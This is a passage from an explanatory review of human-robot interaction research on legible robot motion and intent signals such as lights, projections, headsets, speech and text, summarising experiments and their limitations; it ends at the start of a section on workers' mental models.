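Five people is a tiny sample, but the result is a problem for the whole theory because both formulas depend on C, which is supposed to describe what the watcher expects. A robot that uses the wrong C plans its movements around expectations the watcher doesn't have. The formulas probably worked well for the dot because there is only one obvious way for a dot to move. People can disagree much more about how an arm with an elbow, a wrist and a large hand will move.

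### Do curves beat straight lines?

Other researchers soon got results that seemed to contradict the case for exaggeration. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues put 30 people close to a real Baxter, a two-armed robot built to work near people. A row of 15 cups stood in front of the robot, and 10 of them were targets. As an arm moved, the participant turned a pointer towards the cup it seemed to be reaching for. Each participant saw 150 reaches of five kinds, all lasting eight seconds.

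People settled on the right cup fastest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup throughout. An exaggerated curve, also with the hand pointing at the cup, came second. People were slowest when the robot turned its joints as little as possible, a common choice in motion planning. Minimizing joint movement can still send the hand on a long path, and people often saw it overshoot the cup and come back. They got better at reading this motion with practice, but after three rounds it was still harder to read than the straight, pointing reach.

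Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier findings to the number of targets, and the worked example supports this explanation. Suppose there is a third box of screws at (3, 4). The point (1.5, 2), which was very informative before, now lies on the straight line to the new box. At that point, the formula gives the new box a probability of 0.54 and the correct box 0.35. At (0.5, 2), on the straight path to the correct box, the correct box has a probability of 0.41, the highest of the three.

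Dragan and Srinivasa had noticed that when a robot reaches for the middle object in a group, its most legible path is straight. Zhao and colleagues took the idea of a curved path from that earlier work, but they chose the curve's shape manually instead of computing it for a row of cups. Their result is therefore good evidence against curving the path by default, but weaker evidence against the formula. People also took longer to identify the goal when the hand pointed straight down while following the same straight line, so they evidently look at which way the hand is facing as well as where it is. A cost based only on the hand's position leaves out that direction.

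*Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people exaggerate their movements when they want to be understood. Fourteen people reached for one of two bottles, both while an experimenter ignored them and while the experimenter watched and they tried to make their target obvious. Their reaches took 750 milliseconds on average when they tried to make the target obvious, compared with 650 when they were ignored. Their hands also opened to the widest point earlier, 59% of the way through the reach instead of 71%, and they often changed how they gripped the bottle. They rarely exaggerated the path, except in some layouts where one bottle partly blocked the other. Two people in the pilot did curve their reaches much as Dragan's robots do, but they already knew the research.

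Kebüde and colleagues then gave a simulated robot arm every combination of these four habits and asked 30 people to guess its target from videos. The score was the fraction of the video that had played when the viewer guessed correctly, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. The average was 0.533 with none of the habits. Exaggeration alone made it worse, at 0.629. All four habits together gave the best result, 0.444, but the other three without exaggeration were nearly as good, at 0.458. The change of grip had the largest effect.

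The scoring and the viewing setup may have skewed these numbers. Scoring by the fraction of the video watched before deciding favours slower movements, because the half second a viewer might need to decide is a smaller fraction of a longer video. Everyone also watched from the opposite side of the table on a flat screen, where depth is hard to judge. Kebüde and colleagues think exaggeration may have failed because they applied it in only one direction, regardless of where the viewer was.

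A general weakness of the early methods is that they ignore where the viewer stands. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that these methods assumed an observer who could see the robot's whole configuration at every moment. A worker beside the bench sees the robot from one angle, and its movement directly towards or away from the worker may be almost invisible.

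Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, checked ten legibility scores against people's guesses. They filmed eight hand-designed reaches, cut the videos off at various stages and asked 640 people which of three objects the arm was going for. Most of the scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the share of people who guessed right, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a second test, with 102 people and a simulated arm filmed from three angles, the angle affected how well people guessed, but most of the scores don't take it into account. In that test, Dragan's formula also rated a straight path as more legible than another path that made the goal easier for people to guess.

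These formulas were not tuned to the scene, and tuning might well have improved them. Clutter matters too. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of planning legible reaches on real Baxter robots, with 40 people watching. One method keeps the hand high above the table until it is over its target, then lowers it. The other treats the target as a magnet that pulls the hand and the remaining objects as magnets that push it away. With five objects in a row, people read the two motions about equally well. With 20 objects scattered around, they read the magnet-like motion significantly better, so methods that are equally legible on a tidy table may not be on a cluttered one.

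The robot's build also matters. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) found in several experiments that the merits of each method depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. Kebüde and colleagues read that work as showing that plain or straight motion can be as expressive as exaggerated motion on some robots.

The studies make it unlikely that any one path shape is best in every setting. Bending away from the wrong object makes sense when there are two objects and the watcher can see the bend. On a crowded bench, a straight reach with the hand facing its target is probably the safer default, and it takes almost no extra time.

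### Learning what the watcher expects

If people expect different things of the same robot, the obvious next step is to find out what each of them expects. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes two ways to do this. It also covers deceptive motion and trials with people working beside a robot.

One way is for the person to demonstrate how the robot should move. The robot's software then searches for a cost function under which those demonstrations would be efficient. This search is feasible when a movement has few dimensions but intractable for an arm with many joints, so Dragan instead adapts individual demonstrations to new situations.

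The other way is to change the person's expectations by showing them the robot's movements until they get used to them. In early tests this helped when the movements looked fairly natural, but Dragan and Srinivasa report that it had severe limitations, especially when the movements looked unnatural. The slow improvement of Zhao's participants on the joint-saving path also suggests that people can learn to read an awkward robot, but may never read it as well as one that moves sensibly from the start.

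A more direct method is to learn from people's guesses. Wallkotter and colleagues' comparison included one such system, which scores each movement by how quickly a person identifies the goal and whether the person is right. It matched human judgement far better than the other systems, which was inevitable because it measures human judgement. But every score requires a person to watch the robot.

Researchers have tried to get round this by training models, such as SLOT-V (2022), to stand in for the observer. According to Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues, however, SLOT-V's training data was labelled using existing legibility measures, and its developers checked its accuracy without a user study. A model trained this way could inherit any flaws in those measures.

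The newest systems learn the movement itself. Many use diffusion, in which a program starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a usable path is left. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) makes legibility adjustable, and *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes such methods as covering a continuous range from ambiguous to distinct motion. The latter paper deals with a robot that helps a person steer it. Such a robot has no goal of its own, so its movement has to reveal which goal it has inferred for the person, and with how much confidence.

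Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, built a system that exaggerates a robot arm's motion only when its target might be unclear. The system draws an ellipse around the region between the hand and its target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the arm takes an exaggerated path, and otherwise it takes an efficient one.

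They compared it with Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 system that pulls every path away from the wrong object. The table shows their results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Both measures are scaled to the training data, and higher scores are better.

| Scene | System | Distance kept from the wrong block | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 |
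| Ambiguous | Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Unambiguous | Legibility Diffuser | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Unambiguous | Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Saving exaggeration for ambiguous scenes is sensible, and it fits what Dragan and Srinivasa found about objects that stand close together. The system also ran on a real arm, taking about five seconds to compute a movement. But distance from the wrong block is only a proxy for legibility, and with a third object on the table, this measure could reward a swing towards another wrong target. The training data were 200 computer-generated curves for each task, with no data from people watching a robot. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues leave tests with human observers to future work.

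## Does legible motion help people who are working, walking or distracted?

Most of the people who judged legible motion in the experiments so far only watched the robot. A worker beside a robot has a job to do, and guessing the robot's goal early helps only if the worker can act on the guess. When people can, legible motion helps them start sooner and move more smoothly, though nobody has clearly shown that it saves time overall.

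### Filling tea orders with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) used a shared task instead of videos. Eighteen people filled tea orders alongside a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups. The person had to work out which one, fetch the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins and put them on a tray. Everyone filled four orders with each of three kinds of motion (legible, predictable and functional), and every reach took the same amount of time.

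The main comparison comes from the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot. Coordination time ran from the start of the robot's reach until the person named the right cup or went for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. On the first order, when the cups were well apart, the two motions did equally well because a direct reach already made the goal clear.

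The total time until the last ingredient touched the tray did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Some people who guessed the cup early glanced back at the robot to make sure, and lost some of the time they had gained. The robot was also slower at its half of the job than the people were at theirs, so hurrying would not have made the tea ready any sooner.

Functional motion was significantly worse on both measures, but the researchers had deliberately picked a bad example of it. Their functional planner searches randomly for a collision-free path, so its paths vary. They generated a small set and used the least legible one to show the harm that an accidentally misleading path can do. Some people thought the path was deliberate. One said that the robot "tricked me", and a couple rated this version the most intelligent of the three.

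One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order every round, and got the ingredients almost at once even with the functional motion. Workers on a line with a fixed sequence are in a similar position, and Dragan and colleagues suggest that functional motion may be good enough for such repetitive factory tasks.

### Deciding afterwards that it was obvious

People tended to rate the legible motion as both easier to read and closer to what they had expected, although the researchers had thought predictable motion would score higher on the second measure. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.91). Some people called the exaggerated reach "natural" or "direct", and some wrongly remembered the direct reach as heading for the other cup first.

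Dragan and colleagues think people were rationalising, so that a motion that made the job easier came to seem like the one they would have expected. To check, they ran an online follow-up with 16 people who had no job to do. Participants pictured how the robot would move, then watched both motions and chose the one closer to what they had pictured. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time.

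A worker who says after a shift that a robot moved as expected may only mean that it was easy to work with. To find out whether people can anticipate a robot, researchers have to ask them for predictions before it moves.

### Measuring how well the work meshes

Timings avoid some of that problem. Roboticists call a well-timed partnership fluent, and *Evaluating Fluency* (Hoffman, 2019) codified the timings and questionnaires commonly used to measure fluency.

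Suppose the gearbox arm takes 6 seconds to turn the housing, the worker needs 10 seconds to lay out and fit the bolts, and the arm begins its next turn 2 seconds after the worker finishes. A worker who can't tell which face is coming up waits for the arm to stop, hesitates, and starts 8 seconds into the cycle, which then lasts 20 seconds. If the worker can tell, and starts laying out the right bolts after 4 seconds, the cycle lasts 16.

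| Measure | What it counts | Late start | Early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination time | Time from the arm's first movement until the worker acts on the right goal | 8 s | 4 s |
| Human idle time | Share of the cycle in which the worker is inactive | 50% | 37.5% |
| Robot idle time | Share of the cycle in which the arm is inactive | 70% | 62.5% |
| Concurrent activity | Share of the cycle in which both are active | 0% | 12.5% |
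| Functional delay | Gaps between one partner finishing and the other starting, with overlaps counted as negative | 20% | 0% |

The tea study also recorded concurrent motion, but this measure gave no additional information. People always gathered their ingredients while the robot was still moving, so concurrent motion equalled the time they spent gathering.

It is less clear which of these timings people notice. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) showed online viewers videos of a real person and robot working together, with about 50 viewers for each timing they varied. Most ratings barely changed. The clearest effect was that a team looked more fluent when both partners were active at the same time for 49% of the task instead of 28%. Hoffman's earlier study of a simulated team found no link between fluency ratings and concurrent activity,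 but did find links with human idle time and functional delay. The viewers in both studies were onlookers, so their ratings are weak evidence about what matters to the person doing the work. In the tea study, the people doing the work rated fluency themselves, and their ratings did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion, although their coordination times did.

### When an early guess is little use

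In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was going wrong. Each person watched 64 attempts with legible, predictable or deliberately misleading motion. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded on 25% of attempts for half the people and 75% for the rest.

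Wang and colleagues found that legible motion made no significant difference to how accurately people judged when to step in. They found no evidence either way on whether it made people step in earlier. The robot's competence had a clearer effect. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections with the less competent robot and 3% with the more competent one. But they interrupted about 10% of the more competent robot's sound attempts, compared with 2% of the less competent one's.

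With only ten people in each combination of motion and competence, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The job also gave people little reason to decide early. With legible motion, they let the good robot cover 84% of its path on average before correcting it, and the poor one 96%. In the tea study, by contrast, people couldn't start their own work until they knew which cup the robot was reaching for. Half of the planned failures also ended on the bench close to the right hole, so even a path that clearly revealed its endpoint would have looked much like a success until late in the motion.

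### Which side will it pass on?

Someone walking towards a robot in a hallway also has to make a decision, but about the next few steps. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) examines what a robot's motion should reveal in that situation. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway made of room dividers, 2 m wide and 5.8 m long, putting stickers on an easel at each end. Each time they crossed, a wheeled robot came the other way.

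Each participant encountered five versions of the robot, all built on the same control method. One moved to make its destination clear, as in most earlier work on legible navigation. Another picked a passing side at random and signalled it. Two others adapted the side they signalled to the person. One of these chose the side the person seemed less likely to take, and the other, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side was already emerging from the pair's movements. The fifth moved functionally and signalled nothing.

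| What the motion signalled | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) | Time from settling the conflict to closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Passing side, the one the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
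| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People rated both adaptive versions significantly more competent than the other three. Goyal and colleagues also measured people's average acceleration, reasoning that someone who keeps speeding up and slowing down is having a harder time getting past. Acceleration was highest with the robot that signalled its destination. People walked significantly more smoothly with all three versions that signalled a side than with either the destination version or the functional one.

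The version that chose a side at random kept to the hallway's usual passing side only about half the time, so its choice often didn't suit the person. People still walked more smoothly than with functional motion, but they didn't think the robot was any more competent, and some complained that it failed to adapt to them. Committing early to a side therefore seems to help people move even when the choice is arbitrary, while their opinion of the robot depends more on whether it takes account of them.

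The destination version did poorly because the clearest way to show that a robot is heading for the far end of a hallway is to drive straight toward it, which is also the most efficient route. The person learned nothing new and had to do nearly all the avoiding. Participants said that the robot "took the same path I was moving". They probably disliked it partly because it blocked them, and the study can't fully separate that from a lack of information.

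### Legible, but to whom?

One result fits less well with the others. When Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers did not differ significantly among the five versions. This may be because everyone knew the robot was going to the other end of the hallway, and the question wasn't about which side it would pass on.

The researchers then looked for signs of understanding in the recorded movements. At each moment they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction:

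d = |Δp + τΔv|,  where τ = max(0, −Δp·Δv / |Δv|²)

Δp is the robot's position relative to the person, Δv is its relative velocity, and τ is the time until they are closest. A conflict counted as settled once d reached 0.8 m and stayed there. Suppose a person walking at 1.1 m/s and the robot moving at 0.33 m/s are heading toward each other, 4 m apart and 0.3 m out of line. If both keep going straight, they will collide in just under 3 seconds. To pass 0.8 m apart, they need to start moving apart sideways at a combined speed of about 0.18 m/s.

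With the destination version, they typically settled the conflict less than a tenth of a second before they were closest, compared with 1.63 seconds before with Social Momentum. This is good evidence that the encounters went better, but weaker evidence that people understood the robot, because a robot that swerves early increases the predicted gap whether or not anyone has understood its intention. Goyal and colleagues chose the measure after finding no clear difference in the questionnaire, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

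Even so, the hallway and tea studies both suggest that a designer who wants a robot to be legible should start from the decision the person has to make next, which may have little to do with where the robot ends up. The tea servers needed to know the robot's final goal because it determined which ingredients to fetch. The walkers already knew the goal and needed to know which half of the hallway would be free.

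### Walking with half an ear elsewhere

In a second study, Goyal and colleagues gave 45 new people earbuds and a phone, and had them listen to a passage and answer comprehension questions about it while walking. These participants met only the two adaptive versions and the functional one, and the researchers compared the distracted walkers with the undistracted ones from the first study.

Distracted people walked more slowly than attentive people, at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11, and no longer rated any version significantly better than another. But they still accelerated significantly less with Social Momentum than with functional motion, and settled conflicts 2.35 seconds before the closest approach instead of 0.81. The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did.

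The distraction may have been fairly mild, since 91% of participants got every comprehension question right. The robot was also slow, which probably made it safer to ignore. Both groups came from a university, had average ages of 22 and 24, and were more familiar with robots than most people. Older hospital visitors, or warehouse staff working near a faster robot, could well react differently.

A person who isn't in the robot's way may not look at it. In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers* (Nukala, Sushma and colleagues, 2025), 24 people played a typing game on their phones while a robot brought them a drink. In one round the robot brought two cups, made a sound to get their attention, bowed slightly and turned to bring the right cup closer. People ranked these small movements below both speech and an on-screen picture for showing which cup to take. A robot coming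 down a narrow hallway is hard to overlook, but one standing beside a table probably needs to get a person's attention before its movements can be useful.

### Where the person is standing

Even an attentive person may be standing where the arm's exaggerated motion is hard to see. Nikolaidis and colleagues addressed this in 2016 by projecting the robot's path onto a flat image of what the observer sees and applying the legibility formula to that image. Seen from the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher, so an arm reaching for it exaggerates upwards instead of sideways. If an obstacle hides part of the path, the arm exaggerates only on the visible parts and moves straight on the hidden part.

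In online tests by Nikolaidis and colleagues, viewers watched videos of a simulated arm and guessed its goal correctly 44% of the time when the path suited their viewpoint, and 20% when it didn't. If they had only two bottles to choose from, as in the paper's illustrations, both rates were below the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers concluded that from some angles the arm's path may not be enough to show its goal, and suggested moving the robot's head and torso as well. A path tuned to one viewpoint can also be harder to read from another, which is a problem when people work on both sides of a bench.

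### When the robot is guessing the person's goal

*Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a robot meant for people with motor impairments. The robot infers the goal of the person steering it and has to reveal what it has inferred. It blends its own movement with the person's joystick input. At each instant it chooses the action that maximizes λL + Q, where Q rewards getting closer to the inferred object, L measures how clearly the action points to that object over its nearest rival, and λ sets how much weight clarity gets.

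Fifteen people used a joystick to move a real robot arm to one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Compared with ordinary assistance (λ = 0), legible assistance cut their average joystick input by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. The task took 12% longer, at 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Because the 27% is an average over time, total input fell by less, roughly 18%.

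An earlier simulation with 20 people came closer to showing why. The researchers paused it halfway and asked participants which object the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, 96% with a moderate emphasis on clarity and 99% with a strong one. Assistance with the strong emphasis seemed more intuitive to participants but no better to collaborate with, and some found it too assertive.

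The study didn't directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Clear motion should expose the mistake sooner, which is one of the main reasons to want it. But this robot also takes more control as its confidence grows, so the person would see the error early and then have to resist a stronger push towards the wrong box.

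## When do lights, projections, speech or text work better than movement?

Once a robot arm starts moving, its path can show which box it is reaching for. The path can't show that the arm will start in two seconds, or whether it will stop if someone's hand is in the way. Engineers add an intent signal to show these things, such as a light, a projected path, speech, text or a gesture. Words give people the most accurate idea of what a robot will do next, provided the words are easy to see or hear. Lights work for people who know what they mean, and projections and headsets are best at showing a path.

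### What there is to signal

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and sorted the 172 signals it found into four types. The table adds an example of each type for the gearbox arm.

| Type of intent | What the person learns | Signals found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | What the robot will do next | 93 | A display shows the path the housing will take |
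| State | What condition the robot is in, or what it has detected | 39 | A screen highlights the hands that the sensors have found |
| Instruction | What the person should do so that the robot can carry on | 27 | A voice asks the worker to move a bracket |
| Attention | That the person should look | 13 | A beep sounds before the arm turns |

Signals also differ in how they convey place and time. Of the 172, 105 point to a position or direction in the room, as an arrow on the floor does. The other 67 are abstract, like a beep or a written word, so the person has to work out what they refer to. Some signals appear only when they matter, while others stay on throughout the task. Designers put 114 of the 172 on the robot, 50 on the person (mostly in headsets), and only eight elsewhere in the workspace, for example on the bins that a robot picks from.

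More than half of the signals (94) were for an observer, whose main job is to watch the robot and step in if necessary. Only 18, from six papers, were for a coworker with a separate task nearby. Much of this research therefore concerns people who are free to study the robot, and it may overrate signals that take time to read.

### Guessing what a four-legged robot will do

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of signal on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Each of 210 people recruited online watched ten clips, about ten seconds long, of the robot turning, starting to move, passing someone or meeting a pedestrian at a crosswalk. After each clip, they picked the robot's next action from six options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

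With no signal, participants were correct about 14% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing among six options would achieve. Body movements such as leaning and crouching raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%.

Confidence did not always rise with accuracy. People who saw no signal were fairly confident, averaging about 4.7, though their answers were mostly wrong. Those who saw body movement were three times as accurate but less confident, at about 4.2; they may have noticed that the posture meant something without being sure what. Speech and text each raised confidence above 5.5. When two signals agreed, people were no more accurate than with a light, speech or text alone, but a pair such as speech and text produced the highest confidence, at about 6.1.

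The test favoured words because the text on the robot read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answers was "Turn Left", so viewers only had to match them. The researchers also enlarged the display in every clip, and viewers had no job to do and no noisy machine nearby. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online video may make explicit signals look more effective than they are in person. They also hadn't optimised the body movements to be legible. Words quite plausibly work best for someone who is looking straight at the robot and reads the language, but the size of their advantage is much less certain.

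### Lights, and what people take them to mean

*Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces* (LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues, 2021) compared lights with movement in an in-person experiment. Eighty-four people sorted coloured blocks at a table beside a two-armed Baxter robot. Each of six signals was tested with 12 people, and another 12 saw no signal. The signals showed only which arm was about to move. Three used light: eyes that shifted on a screen, a lamp on the arm, and an LED bracelet near the gripper. For the other three, the robot turned its head, twitched its elbow, or opened and closed its gripper.

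When people rated how strongly they agreed that they had noticed a signal, the bracelet scored highest (5.83 out of 7), followed by the head turn (5.58) and the elbow twitch (5.08). All three scored significantly higher than no signal (2.92) but did not differ significantly from one another. When people circled the signal's source on a picture of the robot, 86.4% of answers were correct for the bracelet, compared with 22.2% for the elbow twitch.

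None of this made the work measurably faster. How noticeable and understandable participants found the robot explained almost none of the variation in their task times. They rated the movement signals easier to work with than the lights (5.45 against 4.69). Many may not have needed a signal, since 17 people said they used the rules of the task to tell where the robot was going. The robot sorted only orange and yellow blocks, which left few possibilities.

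This experiment is weak evidence that signals work better close to the work, although Pascher and colleagues cite it for that claim. Signals on the robot's head were slightly more noticeable on average (5.08) than those near the gripper (4.92). The most noticeable signal, the bracelet, and the least noticeable, the gripper movement (4.00), were both near the gripper. A gripper opens and closes every time it picks up a block, so people could easily mistake the signal for part of the job. Whether a signal looks different from the robot's ordinary work probably matters more than how close it is to that work.

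A noticeable light can still be hard to interpret. Riener, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Communication*, reviewed ten studies of robot lights. Designers used red, usually blinking or pulsing, for robots that were blocked, faulty or unavailable for interaction. In one of the studies, people who saw the same fast red blink variously thought the robot had a fault, was warning someone or was patrolling. Colour signals also exclude some workers, since about 8% of white men and up to 6.5% of Chinese and Japanese men have trouble telling red from green.

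*Investigating the Effect of LED Signals and Emotional Displays* (Ibrahim, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2025) gave green and red yet another meaning. The experiment used an LED strip on a robot arm that shared a table with 18 people. Green meant that the arm would stop for a hand in its path, and red meant that it would not. This is useful to know, and the arm couldn't show it through the shape of its path. But a worker used to other machines might well read green as "running normally". The participants had read what the colours meant beforehand, and the experiment had no version without lights, so it doesn't show how much the lights helped.

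People without such instructions can fail to understand a light signal. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a test in a hallway 1.85 m wide, where a robot used LED turn signals to show which way it would go. The robot turned too late for anyone to react to its movement alone, so the signal was the only useful cue. People didn't understand it, and it did nothing to resolve the conflict. LeMasurier and colleagues cite other hallway work in which turn signals did reduce collisions. Light signals therefore suit a factory that can brief its staff better than a lobby full of visitors.

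### Drawing the path on the floor

A projector can show a robot's route, so people don't have to learn what a signal means. In studies that Pascher and colleagues summarise, people found arrows projected on the floor easier to understand than flashing lights, and projections around a robotic forklift helped bystanders feel safe. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) reports that people typically prefer arrows to plain lines or blinking arrows.

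Projection needs a clear, flat, fairly dim floor. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) lists bright daylight, glare, bad weather and uneven surfaces among the conditions that make projections hard to see. It proposes a system that projects a vehicle's path up to three seconds ahead. A delivery robot doing the same at 1.5 m/s would need 4.5 m of open floor, which a busy warehouse aisle may not have. Feet, carts and pallets would break up the image when the aisle is busiest and the most people need to see it.

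Flat projections are a problem for robot arms because height is hard to show in them. A line projected across the gearbox bench can show which part of the bench the arm will cross, but it can't easily show whether the elbow will pass above the worker's hands or hit them.

### Seeing the motion through a headset

An augmented-reality headset overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room, so it can show a robot arm's whole future path in three dimensions. In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) asked 32 people to judge which of a Baxter arm's 14 movements would hit blocks on a table, as half of them would. People judged the movements through a headset, on a computer monitor, or by watching the real arm with a stop button in hand.

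| Method | Correct judgements | Average time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 11.95 s |
| Monitor | 66% | 19.39 s |
| Watching the arm | 60% | Not comparable |

People were significantly more accurate with the headset than with either alternative. The monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm, even though it showed the whole plan in advance. Everyone watched the real arm first, so practice may have slightly improved their results with the two displays. Spending 12 seconds on one reach may suit someone who approves a new program before the robot runs it, but a worker fitting bolts can't stop that long every time the arm moves.

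A simpler display can help during the work itself. In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (2018), Walker, Hedayati and colleagues had people share workstations with a small drone. According to Wei's (2019) seminar slides on the study, sixty people strung beads for eight minutes and had to stay at least 2 m away while the drone was at their station. They all wore headsets, but one group saw no graphics.

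Three of the four displays significantly improved efficiency: a route marked with arrival and waiting times, an arrow along the planned path, and a large virtual eye that showed which way the drone was facing. The fourth, a radar-like map of the drone's current position, did not. The marked route made the drone's intention clearest, probably because people who know when a station will be occupied can plan around it. The study was small, with 12 people per group, but it measured completed work as well as opinions.

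Headsets can also reveal a mistake before the robot acts on it. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021), people handed objects to a robot that sometimes planned to grasp in the wrong place. Those who could see its intended grasp moved their hand there early and held still. Without the display, people kept correcting their position as the robot approached.

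Headsets have considerable practical drawbacks. Walker's participants found theirs uncomfortable, and in Rosen's study the graphics drifted by several centimetres over long use, enough to show a robot's arm missing a hand that it will hit. LeMasurier and colleagues point out that people without a headset can't see the graphics at all. Researchers at Bowling Green State University and New York University instead used a smartphone to overlay the robot's goals, routes and safety zones. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* reports that this made people significantly better at anticipating the robot. But holding a phone leaves a worker only one hand free for the job.

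### Speech, sound and text

Speech works well for a plan that fits in a sentence. Rosen and colleagues give the example "I will rotate the table", and contrast it with reading out every joint's angles during the movement, which would take far too long and mean little to a listener. At the gearbox bench, a worker looking down at the bolts would have to look up to see a light or path, but could hear a short announcement that the housing is about to turn.

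Factories are often too noisy for sound signals, which is why LeMasurier and colleagues left sound out of their experiment. On a crowded floor, a worker may also hear an announcement without knowing which robot it came from. A vibrating bracelet avoids both problems because each person can have their own. Pascher and colleagues describe a study in which such a bracelet was better than legible motion alone at conveying that a mobile robot intended to avoid someone, and required less effort from the person. But a bracelet can't convey much more than a warning or a direction, and everyone has to wear one.

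Text stays on display for someone who misses it the first time, but it has to be large, in view and in a language the worker reads. Short messages can also be ambiguous. A pedestrian may take "STOP" on a delivery robot's screen as an order. One design in *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021) added the word "ROBOT" to show whose action the text described.

### Gaze and posture

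A robot with a head can signal by turning it. This requires no extra hardware, and people don't have to learn what it means. Pascher and colleagues describe a robot that guided people with hearing loss more successfully by moving its head than by flashing an LED strip. In another study, people readily understood which object a robot meant when it looked at the object while describing it aloud. Gaze works well for picking out one object among several, but it doesn't show when the robot will move or what route it will take.

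Adding a face to a robot seems less useful. Ibrahim and colleagues mounted a tablet beside a robot arm that showed a watchful face when the arm would yield to a person's hand and an angry one when it wouldn't. People found the robot more interactive, but the face did not significantly improve how well they anticipated collisions, how clearly they thought the robot communicated, or how efficiently they worked. In pilot trials, the tablet had been at head height, where people working at the table barely saw it.

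In that experiment, the face repeated what the light already showed, much like the redundant signals in the Spot videos. Combining signals has helped in other studies. In one that Pascher and colleagues report, a robot and a person took items from shared bins, and legible motion together with a display of the next bin worked better than either alone. Unlike someone watching a video, who sees every signal, a busy worker may miss one and catch the other. A second signal is probably worth adding when it reaches people who would miss the first.

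### When the signal and the motion disagree

Cohen and colleagues also made clips with contradictory signals, such as a robot leaning left under the words "TURNING RIGHT". These lowered people's confidence, most of all when posture contradicted a light or words, but confidence stayed at or above the level with no signal. Trust fell only slightly. The researchers had expected a larger effect. The small drop is a little worrying, because someone who sees two opposite signals ought to be very unsure.

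In those clips, one announcement contradicted another. A signal that contradicts what the robot then does is more dangerous to a worker. Suppose the light strip on the robot arm in Ibrahim's study shows green while the arm is in the mode that doesn't stop. A worker who reaches in because of the light would have been safer without it. Such a fault is plausible, since Ibrahim and colleagues had to discard the data of 9 of their 27 original participants because of software malfunctions, including lights and tablets that failed to work properly. Pilots have had similar trouble with cockpit displays of what an autopilot is doing.

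An accurate signal of a bad plan is much less dangerous than an inaccurate signal. In the handover study, the robot sometimes had the wrong goal, but the display showed that goal correctly, so people could adapt to it. A signal should therefore come from the plan the controller is carrying out and change when that plan changes. Pascher and colleagues describe a system that announced a robot arm's new destination aloud and showed it on screens. People understood the arm's intended motion better with this system, even when the arm had to change its route to avoid a collision.

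A robot can signal only a plan it has already made. If a person steps into the arm's path, the controller may change the plan within a tenth of a second, before anyone could read a new message. So the worker still needs separation distances and force limits that apply whatever the robot is signaling.

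## What do workers come to believe about a robot, and how do those beliefs go wrong?

A light or an announcement signals what a robot will do in the next few seconds. To predict what it will do after that, a worker depends on a mental model, a set of beliefs formed from the robot's appearance, what others say about it, watching it work and seeing it fail. These beliefs are often good enough for everyday routine, but they are less reliable in new situations and when the robot only appears to have an ability.

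### What people at three factories believed

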